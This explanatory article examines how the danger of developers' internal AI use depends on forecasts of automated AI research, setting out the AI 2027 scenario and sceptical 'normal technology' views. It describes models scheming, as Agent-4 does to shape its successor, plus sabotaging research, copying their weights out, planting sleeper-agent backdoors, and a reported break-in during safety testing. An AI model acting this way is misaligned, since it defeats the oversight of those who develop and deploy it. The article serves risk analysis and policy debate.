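# How the risk of using AI models inside their developers depends on forecasts of automated AI research

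## What internal deployment is, and why AI research matters to its risk

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI model for its own work. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, generally have their staff use a new model for weeks or months before releasing it to customers or the public. Some models may never be released. Since early 2025, a number of researchers have argued that internal deployment has dangers of its own, and some that it is the most dangerous use of AI, mainly because the models help to build their successors. Whether they are right depends a good deal on forecasts about AI research, and informed people disagree widely about those forecasts.

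Definitions of internal deployment vary slightly. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers systems that a developer makes available only within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish deployment from the earlier development stage by counting a system as deployed once it performs tasks and generates value for the company. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, also include in-house versions of models already on the market if those versions have fewer safety filters or wider access. This broader definition is more useful here, and it treats internal deployment as a way of using a model rather than a kind of model. For example, if a customer and an Anthropic engineer both write software with the same Claude model, but the engineer's version can also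 access Anthropic's training code, only the engineer's use is internal deployment.

### What developers do with their own models

Much of the work is programming. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI uses agents (models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using tools) in six phases of AI research: choosing directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but that agents were still rarely used for high-level planning. OpenAI says that people at the company still set research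 priorities and judge results. The company has also used an internal model for pure mathematics, where it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in the subject. Kwon and Casper also list business uses, such as moderating content and analysing user behaviour.

The version of a model that employees use can differ greatly from the one customers use. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, and that model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be allowed to read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and an employee with the right access can rewrite its standing instructions. Outsiders see little of this, because internal models don't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors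 that public products do. The laws in California and New York that now mention internal use leave much of the detail to the developer.

Developers keep models private for different lengths of time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Delaney and colleagues record that Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April.

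### How a model can do harm before release

Manufacturers test cars and toys before selling them, which is the right time because the buyer is the person at risk. Many AI developers' safety policies likewise call for testing a model before releasing it. The best-known objection to this approach is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR pointed out that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in private, can endanger people who never chose to be exposed to it, and described three such harms.

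One risk is theft. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere and train away its safeguards. METR observes that this risk is harder to undo than the others. A company can end misuse by customers by taking a model off the market, or tell its staff to stop using it, but the weights can still be stolen. Strictly speaking, theft is therefore a risk of training and storing a model rather than of using it. Delaney and colleagues think that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But it is a more attractive target because it is usually more capable.

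Insiders can also misuse the model. An employee with access to a helpful-only version might use it for a cyberattack or to help develop a biological weapon. A safety test run after staff have begun using the model comes too late to prevent this. METR also raises the political concern that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

The remaining harm can occur without a malicious human, because an AI agent may pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Such an agent, working inside the company, could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or try to win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. It could do some of this even during training, before pre-release testing begins. In 2025 this was the most speculative part of the argument. It is less speculative now, since OpenAI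 models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that an AI model that can act through computer networks is more like a new pathogen in a laboratory than a prototype car. A car maker can drive a faulty prototype around its own grounds without hurting pedestrians outside, but a pathogen that leaks harms people beyond the laboratory. METR accordingly concludes that developers should test models before wide internal use, secure the weights early, monitor what models do in-house and tell the public more. It still wants them to test before release, which it considers necessary but insufficient.

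Internal use can therefore be dangerous. But public release exposes a model to far more people, some of them malicious, so the claim that internal use is more dangerous requires a further premise about what the models are working on.

### The loop

Apollo Research supplied that premise in April 2025 by describing a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose a developer gives its research staff a new model, A, which writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results. This research produces better training methods, which the developer uses to train a more capable model, B. B then replaces A as a researcher and, being better at the job, contributes more to the next model, C, which replaces B in turn. At first people do most of the research and the AI assists. As the cycle repeats, people's share of the work may shrink, and they may find it harder to follow what the AI systems are doing. An older name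 for this kind of process is recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that their company's work is heading towards it.

When a developer's researchers use a model to improve training methods, the result is a different model, whereas a lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot leaves the chatbot no better or worse. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, meaning that what a company does with its models in private today determines what it can sell later, and when.

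As the loop repeats, research can speed up, but errors can also build up. More seriously, if A has a hidden goal and helps write B's training data and the tests B must pass, A could pass that goal on. Apollo Research worries especially about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue their own goals while appearing to function normally. It also worries about the people in charge, since a company whose models improved quickly and out of sight could acquire great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

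In AI research, the boundary between internal and public use is not entirely sharp, because rival developers can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its outputs. But a developer's own staff have advantages that customers lack, such as access to its private code, training infrastructure and newest model.

A loop can be self-reinforcing in Apollo's sense without causing an explosion. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build its first new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The second model then takes 9 months and the third a little under 7. This is an explosion, because the developer could build any number of models within four years. But if improvements also become harder to find, so that each model requires a third more work than the one before, the two effects cancel. Every model then takes 12 months, even though each one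 still speeds up work on the next.

### The claim and the three forecasts behind it

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that internal use, above all for AI research, carries the highest stakes of any use of frontier AI. Once a misaligned AI is fully in charge of AI research, the post argues, it can shape the goals of its successors, so a safety check on the eventual public release will probably come too late. The post therefore prefers that developers try out new models in "lower stakes settings than internal AI R&D". "Stakes" here means how much could go wrong, and how irreversibly, so someone can accept that internal use has the highest stakes and still expect public models to cause more harm in an ordinary year.

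AI systems do not have full charge of AI research at present, so the claim rests on expectations about the future. There are three:

1. *Timelines.* When will AI reach a stated level, such as doing nearly all AI research? Forecasters often use a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
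2. *Takeoff.* Once AI does most AI research, how fast will its capabilities rise? At the fast end lies a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate, without needing more chips.
3. *Internal capability lead.* How far will a developer's best internal model be ahead of the best public one? The unit is months of progress at the ordinary pace. If a developer holds a model back for three months while research runs at four times the ordinary pace, its next internal model could be about twelve months ahead.

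Timelines and takeoff are separate questions, but they are easily confused because people who expect automation soon often expect rapid progress afterwards as well. A forecaster with short timelines who expects a slow takeoff might think that AI will do nearly all AI research by 2029, but that slow experiments will then hold progress to roughly its present rate for a decade. Another forecaster might expect no such automation until 2045, but superhuman systems within a year of it, which combines long timelines with a fast takeoff.

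The two forecasts also rest on different evidence. Trends in what models can do bear mainly on timelines. Takeoff depends more on how much extra research effort achieves when the supply of chips stays the same, which researchers can study without predicting a date. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland do this by imagining AI companies with fewer researchers and less time than real ones, but the same total computing power. If such a company would make much less progress, they reason, then a company with many fast automated researchers should make much more. The two forecasts are connected in one way, because partial automation already speeds up research somewhat and so brings full automation nearer.

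### Measuring a speedup

Statements about how much AI "speeds up research" can mean several things, and the numbers differ greatly according to which is meant.

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up programming work. A programmer who uses AI to finish eight hours of work in one hour has a coding uplift of 8.

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output, including code. It is usually smaller than the increase in code output, because researchers also read, plan, discuss and interpret. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives an example based on Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. In his simplest model, AI helps only with coding. If a researcher spent a fraction β of the working day on code before AI, and their code output has risen by a factor M, their uplift is M to the power β. For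 a researcher who spent half the day on code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. A researcher with a new training method may write the code in an afternoon and then wait a week for the test to finish running. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* presented AI researchers with a scenario of advanced AI assistance, and most of them said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint on faster progress.

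*Research taste* is skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Given twenty ideas and enough chips to test three, a researcher with good taste tends to pick three that work. Taste can therefore partly make up for a shortage of compute, which is one reason forecasters care whether AI will acquire taste.

*Overall research speedup* is the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up. It is smaller than researcher uplift because faster researchers still share the same chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt: the speedup equals the growth factor of research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth factor of compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a researcher uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speedup of 1.77. Doubling the pace of progress would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

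The exponents are estimates, and eight times as many lines of code may well contain less than eight times as much useful code. But the example shows how one employee can truthfully report an eightfold gain while a colleague at the same company finds that overall progress has less than doubled.

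## The case that short timelines make internal use the greatest danger

People who think internal use is the greatest danger from AI usually also expect AI to take over AI research within a few years. Their argument has five steps:

1. *Automation.* Within a few years, AI systems will do most or all of the research that improves AI.
2. *Acceleration.* AI progress will then become much faster, because each new model speeds up work on the next.
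3. *Secrecy.* The strongest models will exist only inside a few companies, which will gain more by using them for research than by selling access to them.
4. *Loss of oversight.* The companies' own staff will do less and less of the research, and understand less of it.
5. *Conclusion.* The events that decide whether people keep control of AI, and which people, will therefore happen inside a company before any public release.

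*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, combines all five steps. Apollo Research holds a more cautious version, in which each step could happen and internal use could become more dangerous than past public releases. Others accept only part of the argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the claim about automation and worries about oversight, but does not compare internal with public use. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter that warns of automation and acceleration but does not mention internal use.

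### Why automation might come soon

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. He gave 30% for 2027. His main reason is that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers scale up a working system, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. New ideas such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, matter a great deal but are rare. An AI without much originality could therefore still do most of the research.

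Clark supports the engineering half of this claim with measurements. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But AI agents did worse than human researchers on PostTrainBench, which tests how well they can improve small language models by training them further. The best agents scored between 25% and 28% in the spring of 2026, while the models improved by human researchers scored 51%.

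A computer can score the result in both tests, which makes this kind of work easier to automate than deciding what to investigate. Clark put the odds for 2027 lower because AI had not yet shown the creativity he thinks some research requires. He saw possible early signs of it in mathematics and computer science, but thought those subjects might be unusually open to discovery by AI. He says that if automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that present methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.

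Many people at the leading companies also expect automation soon. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They say it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

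They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A company that slowed down alone would expect its rivals to overtake it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that companies and countries would therefore first need ways to verify that the others were slowing down too.

The signatories are better placed than outsiders to judge how close automation is, since many of them work with unreleased models. But they are a self-selected group. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed soon after publication, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. People trying to automate research may also overrate their chances of success. The letter's mild wording, which Fortune (2026) calls careful and slightly vague, let people with quite different fears sign it. Some insiders go much further than the letter. Axios' *Labs are begging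 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

### How the decisive events could stay inside a company

A company whose model speeds up research has a good reason not to sell it, because its customers would include its competitors. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect this incentive to grow as models approach the level of human engineers. Apollo Research adds that the company furthest ahead would gain the most from automated research, and so extend its lead. Governments can also unintentionally widen the gap between internal and public models, because restrictions on release keep a model from customers but don't in themselves stop the developer's staff from using it. Fortune reports that in 2026 OpenAI had to delay the full release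 of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials became concerned about its capabilities.

*AI 2027* describes where this might lead through a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds its models mainly to speed up its own research. The multiplier in the table is how many times as fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms (its methods for getting more out of the same computing power) as it would without AI. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes three weeks' progress in one week.

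| Date in the scenario | Best model at OpenBrain | Multiplier | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Staff, then the public |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain only |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | OpenBrain only |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | OpenBrain only |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | OpenBrain only |

The authors attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growth in computing power, so a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress makes overall progress about five times faster.

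OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 partly because its safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and partly to concentrate on research. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean external deployment, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-3. By June most of OpenBrain's researchers have little left to contribute, and checking a day of Agent-3's work takes them several days. In July the company gives outside evaluators a week to test a smaller and cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, and then releases it, by which time the full Agent-3 has been doing research for four months.

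Agent-4, a model no customer has ever used, turns out to be misaligned and plans to design the next model to serve its own aims rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence of this. A whistleblower leaks the story, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4 internally. The scenario's two endings, a slowdown and a race, split at this decision.

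A story like this can show that the five steps fit together, but not that they are likely. The authors thought events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than they described, and 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, not their median estimate. The plot also depends on people's choices. If OpenBrain had let the British institute test Agent-3, or if its Chinese rival had been two years behind instead of two months, the committee might have faced an easier decision.

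Outsiders might miss such a sequence of events even if they were looking for it. Rapid AI progress has so far required more and more chips, which are hard to hide. Apollo Research points out that a company that improved only its software would not need more chips. It uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match last year's results with a third of the computing power. If AI raised this rate to nine times a year, the company would make a year's progress in six months, perhaps without building anything outsiders could see.

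### Less time and less understanding

Faster research could bring new medicines sooner as well as new weapons, and is not harmful in itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that assessed the employees' letter in August 2026, describes two ways automated research could make AI more dangerous.

Automated AI research could bring some risks forward. Suppose AI would ordinarily take six years to become able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and governments need four years to prepare their defences. The defences would be ready two years before the danger arrived. If AI progressed three times as fast, the danger would arrive in two years, and the defences would not be ready for another two. IFP worries most about fields in which attackers can use a new capability sooner than defenders can.

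Automation could also reduce human oversight, even if research went no faster. When AI systems choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results, staff may end up approving work that they could not have done and cannot properly check. A company that wanted to keep people involved would still be under pressure to automate because, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes, the first to do so could gain a decisive advantage. Faster research would make the problem worse, since staff who need a month to understand a new training method may have only a day.

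One possible harm is that flaws pass from each model to its successors. Clark calculates that if a technique for aligning models is 99.9% accurate, and the error compounds each time one model builds the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, and it takes many generations. If a new generation arrived every three months, 50 would take more than twelve years, but if one arrived every week, they would take less than a year. Such gradual decay is therefore mainly a worry for people who expect AI research to accelerate rapidly.

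Deliberate corruption takes far fewer generations. Delaney and Acharya note that in 2024 researchers built "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. An attacker who planted such behaviour in a model that trains other models could corrupt all its descendants. A misaligned model like Agent-4 might do the same on its own initiative.

Another harm is the concentration of power, which doesn't require a misaligned AI and would be easier with an obedient one. A coup normally needs many participants, any of whom may refuse or talk. Apollo Research imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who alone have access to their company's newest model, and who use it for persuasion and cyberattacks that would once have required a large staff. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an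 author of *AI 2027*, argues that secret development makes it more likely both that people lose control of AI and that a few of them gain too much power from it. IFP calls the risks from concentrated power speculative, but notes that companies have often used such advantages to do widespread harm.

Secret progress could also surprise governments. In *AI 2027*, America's allies discover that they have been seeing obsolete models, while some Chinese officials, alarmed at how far behind their country is, urge action against Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips are made. But delaying release need not have these effects. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the delay as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms, for example, could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it. This requires the company to tell some outsiders what it has built.

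### Where the argument could fail

IFP identified three claims in the employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would bring serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. IFP concluded that the first claim is uncertain but has empirical support. The other two are hard to measure and rest more on qualitative argument. IFP could not rule them out, however, and thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify preparing now.

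One piece of evidence for automation is that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. IFP also cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% over a similar five to seven days. Clark describes the same line of work as a small-scale proof of concept that had not yet carried over to a production model. The argument's later claims have less evidence, since there is no comparable experiment on whether automated research would leave the public uninformed or put a few people in charge of a country.

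Acceleration is the step most open to doubt. IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, for instance because developers run short of good data, or because skills that models learn in mathematics do not transfer to messier work. In August 2026, Anthropic's own tests showed a faster trend since its Mythos models, but tests by Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speedup.

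If the acceleration is mild, internal models cannot get far ahead of public ones unless companies hold them back for a long time. At 1.2 times the usual pace, a three-month delay would give a lead equal to less than four months of progress at the usual pace. The public and foreign governments would have roughly as much warning of new capabilities as they do now. Staff might still lose track of research that AI systems were doing, as they might even at today's pace. But they would have more time to check it than if the acceleration were rapid, and a better chance of catching a flawed model before it had trained many successors.

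Suppose progress accelerates, but companies release each model as soon as they begin using it. Outside researchers could then examine the model, which would reduce the danger of surprise or of a secret seizure of power. But the company would still use the model for research, so the model could still corrupt its successors. Rivals could also use it for research, which might make the race faster, and criminals would gain access to it too. Release could not be quite immediate either. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so any public copy would soon be out of date. Few customers could afford to run 200,000 copies at once, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3.

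Someone could accept the claims about automation, acceleration, secrecy and the loss of oversight and still deny that internal use is the *greatest* danger. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain publicly releases Agent-3-mini, which evaluators find alarmingly good at instructing amateurs after they retrain it on biological weapons data. The government believes that terrorists who obtained its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Internal use is still the graver problem in the scenario because OpenBrain can keep Agent-3-mini on its own servers, behind safeguards that work well against customers, whereas Agent-4, which it uses internally, runs the company's cybersecurity.

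## The case that slower forecasts make internal use a lesser danger

Some researchers expect AI to transform the world but doubt that the decisive events will happen inside AI companies. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electric power alone. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, however quickly the models improve. They conclude that AI does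 most of its good and harm where people use it, not where companies develop it.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reach a similar conclusion, though they forecast more dramatic change. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they suggest that AI could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, but mainly by doing ordinary jobs in every industry. One of them added, in a discussion of the essay on the online forum LessWrong, that AI will in the long run match or surpass people in virtually every domain. But they doubt that automating AI research would lead to a sudden transformation that nobody outside the company doing it saw coming.

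### The part of the work that stays slow

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is only 5 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the overall speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

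Amdahl's law is stricter than the rule Kwa used to estimate researcher uplift. For a researcher who spends half the day on code and can now write it eight times as fast, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of 2.8, and Amdahl's law gives 1.8. Unlike Amdahl's law, Kwa's model assumes that researchers can replace some of their thinking with extra code, for instance by building both of two designs instead of working out which is better. Real research probably falls between the two.

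In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) applies the same reasoning to software engineering. Engineers first decide what to build, then write and debug the code, and finally deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to answer for it. He estimates that writing and debugging were only about a third of the job. If so, instant coding would make an engineer at most 1.5 times as productive. The economists Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy as a chain with "weak links" of this kind. In their model, automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. They calibrated the model on past automation, so its estimates will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

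The maximum speedup depends entirely on how much of the work people must still do. If they must do a fifth of it, research can go at most 5 times as fast, and if they must do a tenth, at most 10 times. For OpenBrain to improve its algorithms 50 times as fast, as it does in *AI 2027*, people's share would have to fall below 2%. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time now, and that nobody has measured the minimum the work requires.

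Anthropic accepts Amdahl's law and has already seen its effect, since its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. But the company thinks the human share of the work could become very small, because most AI progress is the incremental engineering that Clark describes, and Claude now does that well. Even if Claude never acquired good research taste, people would only need to set directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20 times, before any limits from computing power.

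Anthropic also has some evidence that taste is improving. It picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared their answers with what the researchers did. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

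### What AI agents did with an open question

Narayanan answers that AI is much better at work a computer can check. A program can measure whether a model trains faster, but there is no comparable test for an original idea. A company might therefore announce self-improvement when its model had only tried thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are the settings of a training run). It would fall far short of replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas AI companies draw on.

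In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was on the personas that language models adopt, and the other was on detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

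The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their initial ideas were sensible and resembled the human authors' own, but they gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned about two days of exploration and stopped after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours based on small tests, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours defending the claim that no such solution existed. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that the work was not good enough. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

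This is good evidence that some research still needed people in mid-2026, but it comes from only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and the core team includes well-known sceptics about runaway self-improvement, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way in a rerun of one question. Newer models have since overtaken both, and even at the time the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

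The experiment also doesn't settle the main disagreement between Anthropic and the sceptics. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steady improvement on well-defined measures. If Anthropic is right that it is mostly the latter, agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still do most of the work of building their successors. It is also unclear how long creativity will remain unique to humans. In July 2026, Narayanan thought that language models were nowhere close to the great leaps of human invention, but he allowed that there might be a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematics may be a special case because proofs can be checked, though they can still be hard to find.

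### New work for people

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks that AI gradually takes over. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers, forecasters and company staff discussed a different possibility, the "expanding pie", in which each time AI takes over part of AI research, further progress turns out to need a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. In the earlier example, AI at best cut a project from 100 days to 20. If checking the large volume of AI-written code adds another 20 days, the project takes 40 days and the speedup falls from 5 times to 2.5 times.

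Narayanan thinks this is already happening to programmers, whose work is shifting from coding to deciding and delivering. It has happened before. Since the days of machine code, successive tools have each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, and the number of programmers has grown by a factor of something like 10,000 because there was so much more software to write. He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the crane but does none of the lifting. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that automating a task makes it cheap, so people move to tasks that are still scarce and valuable. A machine that could do every job of 2025 might therefore be unable to do many of the jobs of 2045.

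Toner and colleagues note that, in the expanding pie picture, AI research could advance very fast while people remained central to it. But the picture challenges the expectation that staff will become spectators, as OpenBrain's do by the summer of 2027. If research cannot proceed without people who understand it, a misaligned model has less opportunity to take it over unnoticed.

However, AI may learn the new work as well. When review became the bottleneck at Anthropic, the company had Claude review every proposed change to its code. It estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People can also remain indispensable without understanding much. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

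### What skill at AI research leaves out

Even if none of this holds and AI takes over AI research completely, sceptics can still argue that a system that is very good at improving AI may not be much good at running a factory or developing a drug.

AI companies are unusually well placed to automate their own work because they have records of every experiment and know their models' weaknesses. They have no such records for most other industries, where much of the important knowledge is in people's heads. Toner and colleagues call this missing information "last-mile" data. How much of it a company needs depends on its models' *sample efficiency*, or how well they learn a new task from few examples. Many fields also require *serial experimentation*, in which each trial depends on the result of the last, so even a brilliant scientist has to wait for results. Medical treatments often need trials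 with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference with games and cars. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but their progress took over two decades because they could not practise freely on public roads. Mistakes can also stay hidden until real use. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his view as implying two delays, because developers must wait for real-world data and people may not want to be experimented on while the system learns.

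If transfer is limited, large effects elsewhere will lag behind the automation of an AI company, and governments could use that time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say this is why recursive self-improvement plays such a small part in their thinking. An AI does not remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

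The length of the lag is very uncertain. Some participants in Toner's workshop thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at many other things. Simulations and automated laboratories could replace some slow trials. Automated researchers might also shorten the lag by working on learning from fewer examples, which is already a goal of AI research. Anthropic expects automated researchers' skills to transfer to the rest of science, although it acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

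Some dangers require little transfer of skill from AI research to other fields. Hacking draws on the same programming skills, and models can practice on software quickly and with few resources. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to repair them. A model could also corrupt its successor using only its skills in AI research. The argument from limited transfer is therefore much more reassuring about new weapons or economic domination than about cyberattacks or a flaw that passes unnoticed from one model to the next.

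### Broad automation first

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to noticeably affect the wider world well before research is fully automated. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development, and about half of the growth to giving workers more equipment and other capital. The economy also spends some 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They therefore argue that a company looking for revenue should teach its models ordinary office work and sell them, particularly as much of the benefit of research goes to others.

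They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judge that only 6 of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling samples, using equipment and directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so companies would probably have used it for those jobs first. Several disruptive waves of automation and a great change in public opinion would come before AI transformed science.

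The prediction that other jobs will be automated before AI research is in tension with the argument from limited transfer, which supposes that AI might master AI research and little else. But the public gets some warning in either case, because people would either see other jobs automated first or have time after AI research is automated before much else changes.

The argument is less convincing for AI research than for medicine. An AI researcher does nearly everything on a computer, often in code, so the job could be among the first to be automated. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this would set off an explosion for a separate reason, which is that experiments need chips as well as ideas, but they admit that the evidence on this is poor. Even if they are right about where most of the economic value lies, the greatest danger may lie elsewhere. Selling office assistants could earn a company far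 more than internal research does, without giving a misaligned model any influence over its successors.

### An AI company as one workplace among many

The sceptics expect AI research to continue at close to its ordinary pace, which would leave a developer's internal models only somewhat better than those on sale. A misaligned or stolen internal model could still do damage, but hospitals, banks and rival developers would have tools nearly as good to defend themselves with, and the model's successor would not be vastly more capable than it.

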